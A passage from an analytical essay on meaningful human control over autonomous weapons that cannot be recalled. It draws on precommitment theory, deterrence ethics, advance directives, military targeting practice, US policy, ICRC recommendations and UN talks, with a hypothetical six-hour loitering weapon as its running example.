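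MacIntosh accepts that people learn something from taking some actions. For those, he says, we should either keep the weapon recallable or work out how to build machines that learn from the experience and perhaps stop themselves. But he thinks a person can often reasonably expect to learn nothing new, for example because she already knows the horror of killing. It is always logically possible that the next case will be different, but if that possibility alone required her to reconsider, she would have to reconsider every decision as soon as she made it and could never act.

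He adds that she can learn in other ways, such as visiting the scene afterwards, watching film of the attack, and interviewing witnesses and relatives of the people it affected. This may be better if she is likely to be too squeamish until the mission is over.

MacIntosh is right that the mere possibility of learning something isn't enough reason to keep a decision open. His suggestion about learning afterwards is less convincing, because it helps only the people near the next target, whereas the person in Nussbaum's example changes her mind while the man is still alive. A commander also can't easily know in advance whether her later reluctance will be squeamishness or good judgment, since both may feel the same. If she binds herself against pity, she needs a reason to think that her pity would be mistaken, comparable to Circe's warning.

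He applies these ideas to landmines, which may go off long after they are laid. He imagines an army that is short of soldiers and can protect a remote power installation only with an automatic weapon. He thinks landmines could be acceptable there, because only the enemy and people with the code to disarm them would have reason to approach. The army would also have to make sure that the mines did not outlast the war, by using ones that decay into something harmless or by arranging beforehand to deactivate and collect them.

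The six-hour weapon does well on one of these points, since its mission ends at noon even if everyone forgets about it. It does badly on the other because farmers and families have ordinary reasons to be in the square, and nobody has given them a code.

MacIntosh's concession about unforeseen facts matters more for this weapon than his examples suggest. He says that it can be morally obligatory to stay alert to signs that the launch was a mistake, but he calls the point moot where recall is impossible. It is moot only after launch, because a commander who chooses to make recall impossible also chooses to make herself unable to meet that obligation. She therefore has to count the chance that unforeseen facts will make the launch a mistake as a reason against launching. MacIntosh's own method requires this. He says that fire-and-forget weapons are a problem when they inflict harm that proper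 reconsideration would have prevented, so whoever launches one has to estimate beforehand whether reconsideration will be appropriate.

### Threats that carry themselves out

Ulysses bound himself to resist his own later wishes. People also bind themselves to influence others, which is what strategic precommitment usually means. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes this from the non-strategic kind. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster observes that people may precommit against anger, but may also precommit *to* anger to get their way. For example, a shopkeeper known for chasing thieves whether or not it is worth it may have fewer thefts than a sensible one.

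Nuclear weapons made strategic self-binding urgent. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a view that became influential in the 1950s. On this view, fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but seriously threatening one could be entirely rational.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gave the classic moral version of this puzzle. He imagines a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably reveal the bluff. The threat will very likely work if the nation intends to carry it out. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered it and stop them from dominating the world. But retaliation would also kill many millions of innocent people, and in Kavka's example this and its other harms are conclusive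 moral reasons against it.

Kavka argues that it can be right to form a deterrent intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. This conflicts with the principle, which most people accept without thinking about it, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle usually works because an intention normally matters through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention itself affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

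His argument also assumes that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected result, as long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks people must never intend a wrong act can reject the conclusion, but then has to accept the attack that the intention would have prevented.

The second paradox is that a rational and good person can't form the intention, even though she sees that she ought to, because she also sees that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came. (Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure, but the reason to form the intention is to win a million dollars rather than to prevent a war.) She could form it only by becoming a worse person, for instance one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, so it might be right for her to corrupt herself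 in this way.

### Gauthier on carrying out the threat

In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis allows that it may be good to form an intention that it would be evil to fulfil. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, says this view treats making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions. He and David Gauthier hold instead that if a threat is legitimate, or rational in Gauthier's terms, carrying it out needs no separate justification. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out Gauthier's argument that it is rational to intend to retaliate because having the intention is expected to produce the best results. Gauthier holds that if an intention is rational, so is the intended act, and he concludes that retaliating is rational even though it makes things worse.

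The argument is easier to accept for promises than for threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and he plans to retire to Florida after the harvest. Once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. But if he is a poor liar, he can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it, and he can't be sincere if he believes he will have no reason to return the help. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge the whole course of giving the assurance, receiving help and returning it, which is the best course he can choose.

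The farmer who keeps his word still ends up better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed ends up worse off, or at least no better off, than if it had never made the threat. That seems a good reason to treat the two cases differently. MacIntosh reports that in Gauthier's 1984 theory it was rational to fulfil both assurances and deterrent threats, but in his 1994 theory only assurances.

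The obvious objection to carrying out a failed threat is that the attack it was meant to prevent has already happened. The nation might retaliate so that others will believe its threats in future, but after a nuclear apocalypse there may be no future threats to make. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh responds that adopting a strategy can change what a person wants. She comes to care about implementing the strategy, so she no longer acts against her own concerns when she follows through. This may explain how she could bring herself to retaliate, but it looks a lot like the self-corruption that Kavka described, and her new desire doesn't make the deaths any easier to justify.

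### Handing the threat to a machine

A machine can avoid the problem. Kavka notes that a defender can make a threat more credible by passing control of it to a "retaliation-agent", which may be a person known for vengefulness or a machine that will retaliate automatically. A defender who has neither may have to turn her own future self into such an agent. A defender who installs the machine needn't intend to do anything after an attack, because she has already done her part. MacIntosh suggests that it can be rational and moral to arrange for something that one could not rationally or morally do oneself.

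Installing a machine that retaliates automatically makes the threat of retaliation credible and spares the defender from forming an intention she can't rationally hold, but it doesn't make the retaliation right. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing from risking that one will later kill deliberately. Someone who drives dangerously fast to get a sick person to hospital does the first, and a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang does the second. Installing the machine seems closer to the fast driving, since nobody has to choose to kill after the attack. But unlike the driver, the defender designs the machine to kill under certain conditions, so she can't call the deaths an accident.

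Whether the machine saves lives also depends on how reliably it recognises an attack. Suppose that an attack would kill 10 million people and retaliation another 10 million. If the chance of attack is 20 per cent without the machine and 1 per cent with it, the expected number of deaths falls from 2 million to 200,000. A 5 per cent chance that the machine will retaliate against an attack that never happened adds 500,000 expected deaths, even if the other side doesn't fire back. The machine still reduces the total in this invented example, but false alarms account for 500,000 of the remaining 700,000 expected deaths.

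MacIntosh thinks that threatening a harm that it would be wrong to inflict is permissible only if the weapon is extremely unlikely to go off by accident or through corruption or human error. He suggests that a very sophisticated artificial intelligence might control the weapon more safely than people could, because the decision would be complex and have to be made quickly. People would need to show that this is true before relying on such a system, but nobody can fully rehearse the event it would have to recognise.

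The commander uses the six-hour weapon to attack guns, not to deter the enemy, who doesn't know it is there. A doomsday machine, by contrast, succeeds if it never has to act. She could turn her weapon into a threat by announcing that it was patrolling the square and that she couldn't recall it. The gun crews might stay away if they believed her, and the lack of a link to the weapon would help convince them. But a family looking for shelter might not hear the announcement, or might have nowhere safer to go. The argument from deterrence gives her no reason to endanger people who can't respond to the threat.

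### From the mast to the square

Elster came to doubt that precommitment explains as much in politics as he had first thought. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* he had treated periodic elections as a way for voters to bind themselves against their own impulsiveness. He credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark but close to the truth, and notes that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

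The commander binds herself by leaving off the link, but if the order turns out badly, most of the harm falls on the people in the barn, who had no part in the decision. Ulysses accepted the rope for an experience he wanted, and the rope restrained only him. A closer parallel would be a captain who locks the ship's wheel on a course through waters full of fishing boats so that he can't lose his nerve and turn aside. Even if he does tend to lose his nerve, the people in the boats have a strong claim that somebody should keep watch.

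The rope restrained Ulysses, but his crew kept watch and could still steer the ship. If it had struck a rock, they could have cut him loose, even though his orders didn't mention rocks. The commander's arrangement leaves nobody in the crew's position, because she has excluded her later self, the only person who might have called the weapon back.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend, and notes that the arrangement works through the friend's judgment, which the drinker doesn't fully control. But if the drinker's baby fell ill during the party and nobody else could drive, a device that locked the keys away would be too rigid, whereas the friend could at least think about what to do. A weapon that follows its parameters exactly is like that device. It meets Kis's requirement of exact instructions better than a lieutenant would, and for the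 same reason it can't recognise an emergency that the instructions left out.

Kis thinks that precommitment doesn't always need exact instructions or a foreseen lapse of judgment. In his view, a community may bind itself to representative government because that procedure is more likely than direct popular votes to produce correct decisions, even if everyone remains rational. A commander could similarly argue that, over many missions, weapons without recall produce fewer wrongful attacks than weapons whose users can interfere. This argument serves her better than the comparison with Ulysses, since she needn't claim to expect a lapse of judgment during the mission, but she would need evidence from missions like hers. Kis also requires that those who hand over authority have some way to control its recipient, as voters do when they can remove a government at the next election. The commander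 has no such control over the weapon before noon.

Gauthier's farmer, who keeps his word without tying himself to anything, offers a different comparison. Gauthier allows that even someone who has given a sincere assurance may reasonably change his mind if the situation turns out significantly different from what he had reasonably expected. If the neighbour's barn burned down with the harvest in it, the farmer would not have to turn up to help. A resolute person can refuse to reconsider when a temptation arises but still reconsider when circumstances change this much. Physical constraints such as a rope or a missing radio link prevent both kinds of reconsideration, so they suit people who can't trust themselves to tell a passing temptation from a significant change in circumstances.

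Precommitment can sometimes increase control over a later event. By Himmelreich's test, Ulysses controls whether he survives. If he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, he stays on the ship in all the relevantly similar situations, and if he doesn't, he swims to his death. His later freedom would have been the main danger to the outcome he had chosen. The same could be true of a commander who sends a slow missile to a particular bridge and knows that the enemy can take over any communication link to it. Leaving out the link protects her decision, which already settles what the missile will hit.

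In the square, her decision at six doesn't settle which guns the weapon will attack or who will be near them, and leaving off the link doesn't change that. It ensures that the parameters will operate without interference, which is valuable if an enemy is the likely source of interference. If she leaves the link off because she fears her own compassion, she controls whether she can intervene later, and has chosen not to be able to. When the family reaches the barn at ten, the only effect of that choice is that she can't spare them.

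## Writing the weapon's instructions in advance

If the commander can't call the weapon back, any control she has over its attacks must come from the instructions she gave it before launch. Devitt proposes that commanders set out these instructions in a formal document called an advance control directive. She bases this on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide.

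### Operations too fast, too slow or too crowded to follow

Devitt considers three kinds of operation. In the fastest, such as defence against a cyberattack, a machine reacts before anyone understands what is happening. In the slowest, an underwater vehicle may cross deep ocean at a few knots while hardly anything happens, and whoever is watching gets bored and stops paying attention. The third is the swarm, where nobody can follow so many machines at once, even if each moves at an ordinary pace.

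Her remedy is to change the speed of the operation in simulation before the mission. Engineers slow down a fast operation so that the commander can work through each decision, and speed up a slow one so that decisions come often enough to hold the commander's attention. For a swarm, they can run many trials at high speed and show the commander how the results varied, which helps her write guidance for using the swarm.

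In the six-hour example, the commander's staff could run a ten-minute simulation of the morning a hundred times, varying the traffic, the weather and where people were. If she saw the weapon attack a gun beside an occupied barn in a few of these runs, she might shorten the mission or keep the weapon away from buildings. But she would see such an attack only if somebody had thought to include people in the simulated barns.

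Armed forces already have some of the software they would need. Devitt describes a method for deliberately degrading the information in a computer war game, for example by adding errors to sensor reports or delaying messages. Subordinates who get bad information then carry out orders that may not match what their commander wanted. The tool that applies these effects needs more work before anyone can validate it.

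### What the commander has to know

The commander prepares the directive with a team that includes legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people who know the technology and the kind of operation. The commander who signs it needs to know the weapon in detail. Her superiors need to understand its main decision points and parameters, and Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment.

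The commander must reason about complicated hypothetical situations and understand how one event leads to another. She must know how the weapon reaches its decisions and what makes it stop. She must also convey her intent to it and interpret its reports, which requires some skill with probabilities. For example, a sensor may report 95 per cent confidence that the object in front of it is an enemy truck. Devitt points out that this figure describes how well the object fits the software's model, which may not match the world. In good light, with vehicles like those in the training data, the commander may be right to trust the figure. In fog, the software might classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

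A commander's staff can mislead her even if she is well trained. In medicine, an advance directive may be invalid if the patient would have chosen differently with better information. It carries more weight if the patient discussed it with specialists over a long period than if she had one conversation. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. If officers give a commander only the facts that will get her to sign, she has not authorised the mission freely enough to be morally responsible for it.

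This standard is demanding, since a commander rarely has every relevant fact about a future mission. A more realistic standard would require her to know the test results, where the weapon has failed, and which facts about the square her staff have not been able to check.

### What the document contains

Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive and leaves the specifics to each country. The right-hand column below shows what the commander of the six-hour weapon might write.

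| Content | Possible entry for the six-hour weapon |
|---|---|
| The weapon's capabilities and weaknesses | Can fly for seven hours; recognises vehicles poorly in fog |
| The conditions in which it will operate | Open farmland, dry weather, little traffic before noon |
| Authorised missions and parameters | Self-propelled artillery inside the square, until noon, at most four attacks |
| Legal obligations and other governance | The laws of war and the force's rules of engagement |
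| The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | Protect the town; miss a gun rather than attack a harvester |
| Who is responsible for what | The maker for the recognition software, the commander for the place and time |
| Safety procedures | Keep all friendly troops out of the square until 12:30 |
| What to do with a damaged weapon | Send a disposal team if it comes down unexploded |
| Records | Store the sensor readings behind each attack |

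The entry on conditions is useful because it requires the commander to write down her assumptions. Once the weapon is operating, it compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and notes any difference from the data its users gave it. It then carries out only actions its users have already approved. When communications return, it sends the commander a record of what it did.

The directive should also cover cases in which the machine does nothing. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat and can help the people on board only by revealing its own position. She thinks the commander is also responsible for deciding whether it helps, so nobody can leave that decision to the vessel at the time.

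Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive ought to set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that a directive makes the weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She doesn't specify which limits or prohibitions a directive should include, so a commander could fill in all nine entries without considering who might shelter in a barn. After an attack, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the commander had authorised, which would help them hold the commander to account. The directive gives the commander more control only if preparing it leads to better parameters or a cancelled launch.

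### What happened to advance directives in medicine

Advance care directives began in the 1970s to help patients resist unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. Devitt reports that they have had some success, for instance with dementia patients and with elderly people in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. But she also cites a 2020 article by Morrison, which found a lot of evidence that the directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions and the decisions they face change quickly, and the possible combinations of diseases, treatments and prospects are extremely hard to cover in a conversation.

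She takes this as a warning about sending autonomous weapons into a confusing and unpredictable conflict. But she replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted. Commanders may be able to plan adequately for a small set of functions, and the machine can't revise the agreement or depart from the actions they authorised.

The reply solves only part of the problem. Suppose a woman has written that she doesn't want a ventilator if she has no prospect of recovery. She then catches pneumonia, and her doctors think a week on a ventilator would give her a one in three chance of recovering. Her directive doesn't cover this situation, so a more obedient doctor wouldn't help. Similarly, engineers can restrict what the weapon does in the square, but not who walks into it. A restricted machine is easier to plan for in a collapsed mine, where little else is going on, than in farmland.

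This reply is also in some tension with what Devitt writes about command. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, and concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. But a machine that can't depart from its authorised actions can be agile only where somebody foresaw the need.

The medical comparison is also weak because doctors and relatives read a care directive when the time comes and can decide that it doesn't fit. Devitt considers a different objection, that commanders take the document less seriously than patients do because their own lives are not at risk. She answers that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused a harm they believe was wrong. That risk may well make a commander careful, but it gives her no more information about the square.

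### Directives that patients write against themselves

A psychiatric self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, asks doctors to overrule a patient's later objections, whereas most care directives take effect when the patient can no longer express a view. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she refuses her medication and gives away her savings. While she is well, she asks her doctors to admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts emptying her bank account, even if she then objects.

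Gergel and colleagues analysed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain for a study in *The Lancet Psychiatry* (2021), and 82 per cent endorsed such directives. Most of these gave their distorted thinking when ill as their reason. Those who rejected the idea had practical worries, or thought that their wishes during an illness might still be valid.

The survey measured what people want and didn't test whether the directives work. Most trials have examined weaker arrangements, such as joint crisis plans, which are non-binding agreements between patients and clinicians. A small English trial in 2004 found that these plans reduced compulsory treatment. A larger trial of 569 patients, published in 2013, found no significant effect on compulsory admissions, and some clinical teams had hardly taken part in the planning.

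Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008. The patient must be capable of judging her own interests when she draws up the directive with her clinicians. She must describe the circumstances in which it should take effect and the treatment she agrees to. When those circumstances arise, a judge must still authorise compulsory treatment.

A commander could meet the conditions that apply at the time of writing, since she can be calm and well informed at six and can state exactly what should trigger an attack. But she has nobody like the judge, who considers whether the circumstances in the directive have arisen. The weapon's own software makes that check, and it checks only whether it has detected a gun. The patient also usually knows from earlier episodes what she is guarding against. A commander would need to have used the same weapon many times in similar country to have comparable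 experience.

### What armed forces already decide in advance

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate about autonomous weapons has paid too much attention to the last moments before an attack. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she describes NATO's targeting process. Commanders first set objectives. Their staff then identify possible targets, check that attacking them is legal, choose suitable weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves the targets and assigns them to units, which plan and carry out their missions. Afterwards, the staff assess the results.

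When a pilot releases a satellite-guided bomb at a planned target, other people have already made most of the important decisions. She may be flying above cloud and never see the building she hits. Any meaningful control she has depends partly on being able to rely on those people's work. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over the attack.

This is good evidence that armed forces routinely exercise control in advance. It is less direct evidence of control over the six-hour weapon, because the staff in the pilot's case have studied a particular building. When a target appears unexpectedly, NATO and US forces use a faster procedure called dynamic targeting, in which people find the target, confirm what it is, track it and decide whether to attack. People would normally take these steps for an unexpected howitzer, but the autonomous weapon carries them out itself.

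Air-defence forces also decide in advance how to treat an aircraft they can't identify. US and NATO commanders do this by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. An airliner with a broken radio could therefore be in danger under "free" but should be safe under "tight".

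The commander chooses a status before she knows which aircraft will appear, much as the commander in the six-hour example chooses how sure the weapon must be before it attacks. But human crews apply the status, and the commander who set it can change it by radio when airliners start flying again.

Crews on US cruisers and destroyers come closer to handing over the whole decision to fire when they use Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that the crew program it in advance with "doctrine" statements, which specify its response to objects based on features such as speed, height and course. In its most automatic mode, it can fire at anything that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it. The crew can write narrower conditions for a strait full of airliners than for a battle in the open ocean.

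Preset rules can still fail in situations nobody anticipated. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile approached a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of reflective material that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri. The gun had worked as programmed, but its rules did not account for a friendly ship behind the chaff.

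A human deciding at the time can also make mistakes. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew was under stress and had only a few minutes to decide. Careful rules written in advance might do better in such situations, provided that they cover the case.

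### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, their design must let the people who command and operate them apply an appropriate degree of their own judgment to decisions about using force. Before the department fields a weapon, testing has to show that it will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time, and the 2023 revision added the area and other relevant constraints.

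If a weapon can't keep within these constraints, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The six-hour weapon has no operator to consult, so it would have to break off if, for example, jamming left it unable to determine whether it was still inside the square.

The requirement helps only if the weapon can detect that it has a problem. It can check the time and usually its position, but not whether it is following the commander's unstated wish to spare families.

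Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the department fields them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and similar threats. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it sets no numerical limit on how long one may operate or over how large an area. Because it is department policy, the government can change it without the agreement of Congress or any other country. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may alter these rules.

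### The limits that the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with stricter rules. ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target human beings directly. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. It also recommends that armed forces use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and that people supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

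The six-hour weapon would break at least two of these rules, because there are farms in the square and nobody can intervene after launch. It would meet a further condition in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location or use. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A self-propelled howitzer is much less likely to change in this way.

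The case for banning weapons that target people is similar. A soldier may be wounded or try to surrender, and attacking him then becomes illegal. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. Its proposed ban covers any weapon that a person can trigger by being present, coming near or making contact, and any whose target profile represents people. The commander's weapon targets vehicles, so it would probably fall outside this ban even though the howitzer has a crew.

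### What the United Nations talks produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. By 2023, their expert group had already agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December that year, went into more detail. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States were to ensure this through measures that included:

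- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- safeguards that stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both;
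- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

This draft would have been less strict about the six-hour weapon than the Red Cross proposals. A weapon without a radio link could meet the deactivation requirement by disabling itself at noon. But the draft also prohibited any use in which the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. If the commander had no idea how many people might be near a gun at eleven, she could have broken that rule while meeting every numerical limit.

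The word "context-appropriate" doesn't specify when people must exercise their judgement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked delegations whether people could in some situations exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects and engages a target. The commander exercises judgement this way at six in the morning, and governments still disagree about whether people may do so.

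The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report and listed a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people are to exercise them. Human Rights Watch welcomed this requirement in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) but complained that the United States and Russia, among others, had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations. Dropping predictability and reliability matters for control in advance because a commander can't choose sensible limits for a weapon without knowing how it will behave within them.

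Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate added that one of the paragraphs on control did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, but a government that accepts advance control could agree with that.

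The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets, much as the US directive does, so the six-hour weapon counts as autonomous under the report too.

The report is not binding. Its supporters hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would order negotiations on a treaty, but the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention works by consensus. These talks are therefore unlikely to produce a binding limit on the area or duration of the commander's mission until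 at least 2028, though the existing laws of war still apply to the mission.

### The events that each limit guards against

A limit can protect people from something that the commander has not foreseen, but each one does so only for certain kinds of event.

| Limit | Unforeseen event | Example in or near the square |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | The weapon comes across other kinds of object | A convoy of food lorries drives through |
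| Only objects that are military by nature | A target changes its use after the order | A bus that carried soldiers at six carries schoolchildren at eleven |
| Area | The weapon follows a target, or drifts, to a place nobody checked | A gun drives into a village two kilometres away |
| Duration | The facts change after the commander's last look | Friendly troops enter the square in the afternoon |
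| Number of attacks | The weapon repeats the same mistake | It misreads every harvester in a strange light |
| Only places without civilians | A target turns up close to people | A howitzer stops beside an occupied barn |
| No learning during the mission | The weapon's own criteria shift | It starts to treat any vehicle under a net as a gun |
| Automatic deactivation | The weapon outlasts its purpose | A farmer finds it armed in a ditch the next day |
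| Supervision and recall | Something happens that a person notices but the weapon doesn't | The commander hears at ten that a family has moved in |

The limit on target type depends on the weapon's recognition software and the limit on area depends on its navigation, but the limit on the number of attacks still applies when both systems fail.

The restriction to places without civilians seems the most likely to have saved the family, but its protection depends on how long the weapon operates. The commander has to apply it at launch, and a barn that is empty at six may be full by ten. Suppose her staff confirm at six that nobody is within reach of the barn, and that people in the area travel on foot at 5 kilometres an hour. Anyone who arrives within a quarter of an hour must have started less than 1.25 kilometres away, inside a circle of about 5 square kilometres. By eleven, people could have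 come from 25 kilometres away, and the circle covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres. Making the interval 20 times as long makes the area her staff would have to check 400 times as large.

The commander could shorten the interval and still cover the whole morning by launching six one-hour missions. Her staff could look at the square again before each launch, and by eleven the family would have been in the barn for an hour. She would need a drone or a scout that could see the farm buildings, and either six weapons or one that could fly back for new instructions. Some guns might also get through while she was deciding whether to launch the next mission.

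## When circumstances depart from the plan

If the commander has only one weapon and no scout, she can't check the square again every hour and has to rely on what she knew at six. She assumed then that the farm buildings were empty, that the gun crews would fight, and that the town would need protection all morning. She also assumed that the weapon's sensors would work as well as they had in trials and that the enemy didn't know about the weapon. A divergence is a difference between what a plan assumes and the actual circumstances. Any of these five assumptions can fail by eleven, and each failure weakens her control in a different way.

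### Refugees reach the barn

The commander could have foreseen that a family might shelter in the barn, even though she didn't know this family would come. People near a battle often move, and a barn is an obvious place to hide. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC expects whoever activates a weapon to allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before each strike, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings leave few possible outcomes.

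If her staff know from earlier weeks that refugees reach the farms before noon on about one morning in ten, she can account for this when she chooses the hours, as she did with the harvesters. Her control shrinks as the morning goes on, because it becomes more likely that somebody has arrived without her knowing. But she still decides how much of this risk to accept, for example by ending the mission at eight. If the weapon could recognise civilians and had instructions to spare them, she would keep more control after they arrived. It would still have to detect them, though, and most sensors can't see through barn walls.

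### A crew gives up

Now suppose that the barn is empty but the howitzer's crew want to surrender. When they hear a drone, they climb down, lay their rifles on the ground and raise their hands. It is illegal to attack soldiers who are surrendering, and the commander could easily have predicted that a crew might surrender. But she can't describe surrender in terms the weapon can use.

The weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. A gun has the same shape whether or not its crew have surrendered. Adding a profile for surrender would be hard because, as the ICRC points out, the law recognises no single sign of it. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a wish to talk. A man who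 puts down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as a man about to shoulder his rifle. A badly wounded man may wave incoherently or lie still.

A lieutenant would probably understand that the crew meant to surrender, and she might lead them away before blowing up the gun, which is still military equipment. The commander's weapon can't do either. The commander has no control over whether it spares the crew. She lost that control at six, when she chose a weapon that couldn't recognise surrender for a task in which surrender was possible. She could have avoided this by choosing targets without crews, such as unattended radars.

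### A ceasefire begins at ten

Suppose next that the two governments agree a ceasefire from ten o'clock, but nothing in the square looks different. At eleven the weapon finds the howitzer, with its crew at their posts and no civilians nearby, and destroys it. The weapon has stayed within every parameter, so the commander has kept control in the sense that it attacked the kind of thing she specified in the place she specified. But she has lost control over whether it serves her purpose, because the town no longer needed protection and the attack might restart the war.

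The ICRC notes that the military advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* is a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published without endorsing. Its author values people's power to end a war by saying "Enough" and fears that machines might eventually pursue conflict for its own sake. The six-hour weapon is a much smaller problem because it stops at noon, but for the two hours before then neither government can make it observe the ceasefire.

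At ten, the commander has lost the radio link and can't control the weapon, but she still has some influence over what it finds. Her superiors may be able to contact the enemy and ask him to keep his guns and crews out of the square until noon. If she had heard about the family in time, she might have been able to warn them too. The time limit makes such a warning more useful, because people are more likely to stay away from a place if they know when they can return.

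### Sensors meet conditions that nobody tested

On another morning, farmers burn stubble in the next valley and smoke drifts across the square. Nobody tested the weapon in this kind of smoke. The commander chose six hours because she believed the weapon would attack one harvester in a hundred, and this figure may now be far too low. In the earlier cases she could at least make a reasonable estimate of the risk, but here she loses control of the risk itself without warning. Her limits on time, area and the number of attacks should still hold.

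A good average record is only partly reassuring. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini observe that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Hardly any soldier would make either mistake, so a weapon could make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still attack something that any soldier would have spared.

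During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system met conditions that its designers and trainers had not adequately prepared for. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

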